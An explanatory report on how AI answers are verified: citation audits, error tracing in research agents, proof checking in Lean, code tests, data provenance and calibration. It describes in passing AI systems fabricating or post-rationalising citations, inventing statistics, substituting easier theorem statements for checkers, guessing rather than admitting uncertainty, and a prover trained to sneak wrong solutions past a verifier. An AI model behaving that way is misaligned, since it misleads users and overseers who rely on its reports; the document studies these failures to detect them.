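Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran the first three checks on 14 models that wrote cited reports on research questions. A program matched each sentence with its citations and downloaded the pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the same subject as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in it. If the page contradicted a fact or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain, the citation failed. These are the results for six of the models:

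| Model | Link works | Page is on the subject | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The 11 leading commercial models scored between 39% and 77% on the last measure. A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages would probably overrate these reports. Newer models weren't always better: Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. All of these models now have successors, whose scores may differ.

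The percentages depend on how much of each page the judge read. For the relevance check, it read at most 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words). Onweller and colleagues don't report a limit for the support check. If the same limit applied, the judge would have rejected statements whose evidence came further down a long page, and the true figures would be higher. The rule for matching sentences with citations could also have lowered the scores, because it counted a citation at the end of a passage for every uncited sentence before it, including any the citation wasn't meant to support. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, which is few for a study of thousands of citations.

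More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. They attribute the drop to models with many sources mixing up which fact came from which source. That is plausible, but they don't give the number of citations behind each percentage, and a report written after two tool calls probably contains few.

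The amount of text the writing model gets from each source may also affect how well its citations support its claims. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model on a laptop write cited briefs on 63 research topics. The cited sources supported 45% of the model's claims when it was given 400 characters of each retrieved source, and 58% when it was given 1,500. An agent that opens more pages but keeps less text from each could lose accuracy for the same reason, though Chaganti tested only the small model.

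### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually summarise the support check with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that their cited sources support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the statement they are attached to. Suppose the parent's assistant makes five statements that need a source and attaches eight citations to them:

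| Statement | Citations | Citations that help | Do they support the whole statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen. | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| The limit for a single dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram. | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Wait at least four hours between doses. | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Give at most four doses a day, in Britain or the United States. | 1 | 1 | No, the page covers only Britain |
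| The liquid works faster than tablets. | 1 | 0 | No, the page is about storage |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 3 of 5 |

Citation recall is 3/5 = 0.60 and citation precision is 6/8 = 0.75. The two can differ because a citation can help support a statement without being enough, as in the fourth statement. Researchers score such citations differently. ALCE, a widely used set of citation tests that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, gives a citation no credit unless the whole statement has support. By that rule, precision here would be 5/8, or about 0.63. Chaganti uses "citation recall" to mean the share of a list of reference papers that the brief cites, so scores from different studies may not measure the same thing.

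Neither number measures whether the cited page is right. A page that contains a false claim fully supports an answer that repeats it. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports an example from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF). A citation of one of these state-run outlets could pass every check described so far.

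### Which part of the system made the mistake

Research agents are often teams of programs that run on language models. A searcher finds pages and summarises them, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Each handover can lose a citation or change a fact.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors through three open-source systems on 20 research questions. They started with sentences in the final report that needed a source but lacked adequate support. For each one, a language model compared the sentence with the material that the orchestrator had received, looking for four kinds of mistake:

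- The material doesn't support the sentence (a hallucination).
- The material supports the sentence, but only through notes that had no citation.
- The material had citations and the orchestrator dropped them all.
- The orchestrator kept some citations but not enough to support the sentence.

If the model found any of these, it attributed the fault to the orchestrator. Otherwise it repeated the test on the agent that had supplied the material.

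Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 30% of its errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. But when Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences written by each agent, they found errors in 31% of the orchestrator's sentences and 71% of the researcher's.

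One reason for this is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. Another is that the method works backwards and stops at the first agent at fault. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore shows where a developer could have caught most errors, but some of those sentences may also have had earlier faults.

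TrajectoryKit ran a small model at every stage and failed in a different way, with hallucinations making up 95% of its errors. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attributed it to a source that didn't contain it.

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator excerpts copied from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes, since only 3.8% of the excerpts had been faulty. The other added an instruction not to use information without citations. On 50 questions, each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to almost 70%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the excerpts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The standard errors on recall were 3 to 4 percentage points, so chance could explain some of that gain. The automatic method also makes errors, and agreed with human labels on 38 of 50 sentences.

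### When the source has the number but not the reason

A citation can support the figures in an answer but not the explanation given for them. Open Knowledge Foundation's *MCP for open data portals* (2026) describes a pilot that connected an AI assistant to official data in Brazil and Uruguay, so that people could ask questions and trace the answers back to the datasets. The Uruguayan data covered energy imports, generation and installed capacity. When asked about a change in those figures, the assistant partly attributed it to "climate factors", but the dataset contained no climate data.

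A link to the dataset would have passed the first two checks, and anyone who looked up the figures would have found them. The explanation may also have been true, since dry years reduce hydroelectric output. This makes the lack of evidence harder to notice. Splitting the answer into claims would have separated the figures from the explanation, but the checker would still have needed to know that generation data can't establish why generation changed.

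In the pilot, people who knew the data caught the problem. The foundation used real questions from the two governments as tests and rewrote the descriptions the model uses to identify what each dataset covers. The World Economic Forum's *How organizations can publish knowledge that AI can use responsibly* (2026) proposes that statistics offices publish test questions, with notes on what the data can't show. For some of those questions, the right answer would be that the data don't show why something happened.

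### Audits of news answers

In the largest audit of citations in everyday use, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC led the audit, which covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Problems with sourcing were the most common, at 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

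Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. The overall figure of 31% is therefore a poor guide to any of the four.

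In the BBC's part of the audit, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study. The broadcasters have a stake in the findings because assistants compete with them for readers, and the EBU used the audit to call for tighter enforcement by regulators.

In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the 2025 figures. The closest to an update is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026). Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting in six regional services. The best systems answered more than 90% correctly when they could choose from a list, but their accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when they had to write the answer themselves.

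These results don't show how far assistants have improved since the audit, because short factual questions are easier to grade than whole answers and leave out most of what the journalists examined. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgment, so a chatbot can do well on such questions and still mislead.

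Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), so few readers are likely to notice a bad citation.

### Did the model use the source?

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the assistant answers "Berlin" and cites a page that says so. The citation is correct, but the model had almost certainly learned the answer in training and may have selected a page that agreed with it. Wallat and colleagues call choosing a source to fit an existing answer post-rationalisation. They consider a citation faithful only if the page was among those the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A reader can check whether the page supports the statement but not whether it had a causal effect, because the answer and the link look the same whether it did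 or not.

Even when a cited page supports an answer, it can matter whether the model used that page to produce it. It doesn't matter for the capital of Germany, but a doctor may rely on an assistant because it seems to work from current guidelines. If the model answers from memory and adds the guideline afterwards, it will probably keep giving the old answer when the guideline changes.

To test Command R+, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support any claim, so they assumed that a model citing the altered document was matching words instead of using content. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if it was a random one, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant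 but not cited it, and 55% if the model had earlier cited it for something else.

The 57% is the share of altered documents of one kind that the model cited, although the abstract describes it as a share of citations and Rao and colleagues repeat that description. It therefore doesn't show that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. Some of the relevant documents may also have contained real support for the statement. The experiment does show that at least one model from 2024 can cite a document because it contains a matching phrase.

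### Removing passages to measure their effect

ContextCite, a method by Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues at MIT (2024), tests the causal condition directly. It removes parts of what the model read and measures how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer. The steps are as follows:

1. Cut the retrieved text into passages, usually single sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, about half each time.
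3. Have the model compute the probability p of the original answer, given only the passages that remain. It doesn't need to write a new answer.
4. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, so that adding up effects makes sense.
5. Repeat this a few dozen times, then fit a linear model that predicts the converted value from which passages were present.
6. Rank the passages by their weights in the linear model.

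LIME, an older method for explaining classifiers, also fits a simple model to the effects of random removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a linear model that sets most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. They found that 32 rounds of removal could be enough even for long texts.

Suppose the parent's assistant read three passages: A gives the limit per kilogram, B explains how to convert pounds to kilograms, and C describes the manufacturer. To keep the arithmetic short, this example removes one passage at a time:

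| Passages present | Probability of the same answer | log(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| B and C | 0.20 | −1.4 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 2.2 |

Removing A lowers the value by 3.6, removing B lowers it by 0.8, and removing C doesn't change it. The weights are therefore 3.6, 0.8 and 0, and A mattered most. If the assistant had cited C for the dose, the citation would be unfaithful. If the probability had stayed near 0.90 with all three passages gone, the model would have been answering from memory, and citing any of them would be unfaithful.

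A linear model can mislead when passages overlap. If two pages both give the limit per kilogram, either may be enough for the answer, so removing just one changes almost nothing. The linear model typically divides the credit between them and understates how much the answer depends on having at least one. The method also needs the language model's probabilities for text it has already written, which many commercial services don't supply.

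A large weight doesn't mean that the passage supports the answer. A page with a wrong dose could have a large weight because it caused the model to answer incorrectly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues relied on this when they used ContextCite to find passages that an attacker had planted to change an answer. A full check of a citation needs both the reading test and the removal test.

### Tracing an answer to training data

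When a model answers from memory, the source is somewhere in its training data, which can contain trillions of words. Researchers search for it in three main ways, and each finds something different.

The simplest method is exact text matching. OLMoTrace (2025), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, works on the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the ones least likely to occur by chance, and displays up to ten training documents for each. It does this within seconds by using an index of the whole dataset. A match proves that the training data contained the words, but not that the model learned them from that document, because a phrase such as "15 milligrams per kilogram" probably appears on thousands of pages. If the model learned a fact from one page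 and put it in different words, exact matching won't find the page.

Influence functions aim at cause. They estimate how an output would change if one training document had counted slightly more during training. Write θ for the model's parameters, f(θ) for a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the answer, and L(z, θ) for the model's error on training document z. The influence of z is then

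influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last term, ∇L, measures how the error on z changes with each parameter. H describes the curvature of the total training error, and multiplying ∇L by −H⁻¹ gives the shift in the parameters that extra weight on z would cause. The first term, ∇f, converts that shift into a change in the output. A positive result means more weight on z would have made the answer more likely.

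For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. For small models, the most influential training documents tended to share words with the output, while for the largest they were often related in theme. But a document's influence almost vanished when it gave the key phrases in the opposite order.

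The estimates are hard to verify because the direct test requires retraining the model without the document. They also describe a small change to a finished model, which may differ from the result of retraining. For most outputs, Grosse and colleagues could score only a small part of the training data, so they may never have examined the most influential document.

Similarity search is much cheaper. A program turns every document into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the documents closest to the answer. Unlike exact matching, it can find a page that makes the same point in other words. (The developers of Steerling-8B, a language model built around concepts, also offer tracing to training data.)

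However, a page's resemblance to an answer isn't evidence that it caused the answer. For the answer of 177 milligrams, a similarity search would return pages about children's doses, and the model may well have learned the dosing rule from pages like those. But it also had to do the arithmetic, which it probably learned from exercises that don't mention paracetamol. Removing every page the search returned might not change the answer, because thousands of other pages state the same rule.

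## Checking mathematics, code and data analysis by program

The dose of 177 milligrams depends partly on arithmetic, which a pocket calculator can check without a web page or a language model. The calculator gives the same result every time, however the answer is worded. By contrast, the trained checkers that compare prose with documents got about a quarter of their verdicts wrong. Programs can check many steps in mathematics, computer code and data analysis as reliably as a calculator checks a sum.

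But someone first has to tell the program what to check. If a drug dose is calculated by multiplying the wrong numbers, say 15 × 26, a calculator will still confirm that the answer is 390. Many of the errors that remain after checking in mathematics, code and data analysis are of this kind.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs so that a computer can check them. The author first writes the statement in Lean's notation, using definitions from a library, such as that of a prime number. The author then writes the proof, which Lean's software expands into very small logical steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the proof.

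Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts years. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that by November the same job took 30 hours. The translation ran to 13 million lines. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at it, but his computer ran out of memory during the check and he had to borrow one with 500 gigabytes, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog.

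Formalising old proofs also exposes mistakes in them. The startup Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages.

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about number sequences, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof was invalid and exploited a missing check in the kernel. An older version of a second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report.

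Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and users can check a proof with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four has its own proof of consistency, which means, roughly, that its checking method can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is sound. An invalid proof would pass only if every kernel had a flaw that let it through, so the kernel is no longer the most likely place for an error.

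### A true theorem with the wrong meaning

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. For example, 20 is 7 + 13. Someone might try to write it in Lean, starting from 6, by requiring that the two primes add up to n with nothing left over:

```
theorem goldbach_lookalike :
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 6 → Even n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0
```

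In words, for every even number n that is at least 6, there are primes p and q such that p + q − n is zero. In ordinary arithmetic, this is Goldbach's conjecture. But Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero and 6 − 20 equals 0. Setting p = q = 3 therefore satisfies the condition for every n. The theorem is true and its proof takes one line, but it has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

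In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) submitted a statement built on this trick, and it passed all six kernel checks. Yet 3 + 3 was the right sum for only one of the 999,998 even numbers tested, which was 6. Checking with more kernels would not have helped, because the proof was valid.

Karazoupis ran the checks with Comparator, a tool that stops an AI from substituting an easier statement for the one it was asked to prove. According to its page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the user puts the statement in one file and the proof in another, and lists the axioms that the proof may use. Comparator can't help if the user's own statement is wrong.

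A misstatement that happens to be false does less harm, because nobody can prove it and so the mistake gets noticed. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This matters for theorems with very long statements, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully. In the Xena post, he calls the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a slip in a definition would probably have made the statement false.

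That reasoning is less reassuring when the same AI writes both the definitions and the proof, since it can choose definitions that make the proof easier. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) uses the term "semantic debt" for what builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. The library still passes every check, but its users lose track of what the theorems mean.

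### OpenAI's proofs of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results from an internal model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Buzzard counts 722 papers, around 45% of them with Lean code, while Quanta Magazine puts the share with formal proofs at about a third. A sign error, the kind of mistake Lean's proof checker should catch, has since forced the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

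Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38, or one in eight, had code that didn't include the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader could wrongly assume that having Lean code meant a computer had checked the main result.

OpenAI announced three larger results on 26 October. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. One result was that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five experts spent about a month examining it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof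 by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a fault that proof checkers don't detect.

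A mismatch can also arise between the Lean proof and the written one. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written argument. If the Lean statement is right, the theorem is true even if the two proofs differ, but the check then doesn't establish that the written proof, the one people will read, is correct. They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, though this worst-case result doesn't tell us how often translations go wrong in practice.

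### Tests and their two errors

Programmers check most code by running tests. A test gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected output. Unlike a proof, a test covers only the cases somebody thought of.

Suppose an AI writes a program that takes a child's weight and its unit, and returns the largest single dose of paracetamol. One test enters 10 kilograms and expects 150 milligrams. A program that ignores the unit will pass this test but return 390 milligrams for a child of 26 pounds. Another test enters 26 pounds and expects exactly 177 milligrams. A program that correctly returns 176.9 will fail it. Adding tests makes faulty code less likely to pass, but each added test could also wrongly reject correct code.

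SWE-bench Verified was for a time the best-known test of AI programmers. It has 500 tasks taken from real problem reports in open-source projects, and a model passes a task if its change to the code satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after having programmers screen the tasks, but in February 2026 it announced that the scores were no longer informative. It had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected working solutions. One set of tests required a function with a particular name that the task description didn't mention. Because OpenAI audited tasks with many failures, the 59% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it still amounts to about 82 tasks, or one in six of the 500. Models had also been trained on some of the problems and their solutions, so they might pass by reproducing a solution from the training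 data.

Tests that pass bad code are just as much of a problem. In a March 2026 study by the evaluation organisation METR, maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests and would have rejected about half of them.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, judges a code change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. This standard is closer to what an employer wants to know, but maintainers can disagree about what to merge, so the score depends partly on the human judgment that tests were supposed to remove.

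### Linking each number to its computation

A data analysis might report that third-quarter revenue grew by 12.3% and conclude that demand is recovering. A program can repeat the calculation but can't settle the conclusion. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, built a system that keeps the two apart. An AI agent writes and runs code as usual, and the system records how everything in the answer depends on the data:

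1. Each time code runs, the system notes which stored values went into each new one. The growth figure, for instance, came from two revenue totals, and those came from the sales table.
2. The agent attaches a sentence, such as "Third-quarter revenue grew by 12.3%", to a stored value. The system refuses if the value doesn't exist.
3. The agent can derive a further claim from earlier ones, but it has to name them and write down its reason.
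4. The agent picks the claims for its answer. The system traces them back to the raw data and drops whatever the answer doesn't use.

A reader can rerun the code to check the 12.3% and see which claims the recovery depends on. In the Uruguayan pilot described earlier, an assistant attributed a change in energy figures to "climate factors" although it had no climate data. A record like this would have made the lack of data easy to spot, but it wouldn't have prevented the claim. The system also doesn't test whether a sentence describes its number correctly, so an agent could attach "Profit grew by 12.3%" to the revenue figure.

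Jin and colleagues measured the share of claims in an answer that a reader could recover from the evidence provided. The share was 87.6% for their 8-billion-parameter model, VeriGraph, and 78.5% for GPT-5.4, the best of the other models. The other models provided an ordinary record of their code and its output, so part of the gap probably reflects the difference in format. VeriGraph and Claude Opus 4.5 effectively tied on answer quality, with scores of 73.7 and 73.2.

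An answer can be poor even when its claims are traceable. One version of the model, trained on single steps but never on whole analyses, scored 95.0% on traceability but only 37.8 on quality.

### Training models to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train a model so that its solutions are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A small model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, then earned rewards in one role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in another for wrong solutions that it accepted. The researchers retrained the verifier on these solutions and repeated the cycle.

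As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the honest solutions, although they had played no part in the training. But the honest prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained purely to get right answers. That model's solutions, however, became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as they did judging solutions from before the training.

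Later work has tried to avoid this drawback. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) by rewarding written proofs that another model graded as complete and rigorous. The grader is a strong model, so the training favours correct proofs more than readable ones.

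With VeriGraph, checkability and quality rose together. The model scored 65.4 on quality when Jin and colleagues rewarded only good final answers, and 73.7 when they also rewarded code that ran and conclusions that followed logically. However, it had scored 70.4 before either kind of training, so rewarding answers alone lowered its score, and the comparison may overstate the benefit of the added rewards.

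Lean is an extreme case of a weak checker. Its kernel only applies a few logical rules, yet it can check a proof of 13 million lines that no person could read. A solution that is easy for a weak checker to check will help people only if the checker has difficulty with the same things they do. OpenAI's verifier, which read ordinary written solutions, partly met this condition, but Lean's kernel doesn't.

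### Verified but not understood

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners declared that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, in a statement that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and eventually taught to students. A company that treats these problems as a benchmark can get the solution without anyone studying, simplifying or teaching the ideas behind it.

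Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, had worked on one of the problems that OpenAI solved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he wrote that OpenAI's paper explained routine preparation at length, then introduced the central idea deep in the text without any sign that it was important. The paper came with a Lean proof, but Yuen wrote that the proof gave no understanding.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Nguyen argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed, and that the classification of finite simple groups was already more than any one mathematician could absorb. Nguyen also argues that groups of people can work out what an AI's proof means, as they do with human proofs.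 The Yang–Mills committee shows that this is possible, but five experts took a month to confirm what a single theorem established, and OpenAI had released 722 papers on one day.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires every submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee said it introduced the rule because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, so some could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, but they would at least have to learn it.

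## Estimating which answers are likely to be wrong

A checker can settle a claim only if someone has published evidence about it or a program can recompute it. In the LLMpedia audit, the checker found no evidence either way for 43% of the claims about subjects six links from the starting article. For claims like these, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong may be the best help available. Readers can use it to decide which claims to check, and developers can make a system decline to answer when its confidence is low. But the estimate usually comes from the same model as the answer, so one mistake in what the model learned can make both wrong.

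### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Suppose a medical assistant answers 400 questions and states one of three confidence levels each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 70% | 100 | 65 | 65% |
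| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The assistant is overconfident where it matters most, because people are least likely to check an answer given with 95% confidence. Researchers often summarise such a table by the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is (200 × 15 + 100 × 5 + 100 × 0) / 400 = 8.75 percentage points.

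Good calibration alone doesn't make the estimates useful. The assistant got 275 of the 400 questions right, or about 69%. If it reported 69% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be close to zero, but nobody could tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure how often a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. This figure, known as AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

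### Why models guess

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such answers to two stages of training.

In pretraining, a developer fits the model to a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues relate writing true statements to the task of telling true statements from false ones. Their test set for that task is half true statements and half plausible errors picked at random. The model serves as the classifier, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

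error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − |V| / |E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is tiny because every person has 364 wrong dates, and pretraining normally makes δ small. No pattern connects names with birthdays, so the model can't classify the ones it has never seen, and the inequality implies that it will also write many wrong ones.

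Counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests reward it for guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth might still score such an admission below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

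They propose that test instructions state a confidence target t, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining, and a deduction of t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should decline, because answering would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points.

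*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts this account with a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a list of known answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination. That would include "I don't know", even though getting no answer is very different from getting a wrong one for a parent asking about a dose.

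A more practical objection is that benchmarks aren't the only thing that rewards guessing. Developers also train models on human ratings, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Changing the benchmarks wouldn't remove that incentive. Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading is plausible, but they report no experiment testing whether a model guesses less when a developer changes the scoring.

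### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. Miao Xiong and colleagues tested this on several models in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024) and found them overconfident. The models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, much as a person might.

A less direct method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability it assigns to the word "true". Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave a calibration error on multiple-choice questions of 0.7 percentage points after pretraining and 7.4 points after reinforcement learning.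 Even the higher error is much smaller than that of the percentages models give when asked, but most users see only the text, not the probabilities.

### Sampling the answer several times

If a model is guessing, it will often guess differently the next time. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much the meaning of the answer varies:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
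2. Compare the answers in pairs, using a small language model trained to judge whether one statement implies another.
3. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "177 milligrams" and "0.177 grams" belong together although the wording differs.
4. Work out the share p of the answers in each group, and add up −p × ln p over the groups.

Suppose the parent's assistant answers ten times. Seven answers give 177 milligrams, two give 390 and one gives 500. The semantic entropy is

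−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the nat, which belongs to natural logarithms. These are the results for other sets of ten answers:

| Ten sampled answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All give 177 mg (right) | 10 | 0 |
| 177 mg, 390 mg and 500 mg | 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| All different | 1 each | 2.30 |
| All give 390 mg (wrong) | 10 | 0 |

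Semantic entropy detects guesses, but its main weakness is that it misses errors the model learned thoroughly or makes systematically. As the last row shows, an assistant that skips the conversion to kilograms every time scores 0, the same as one that is always right.

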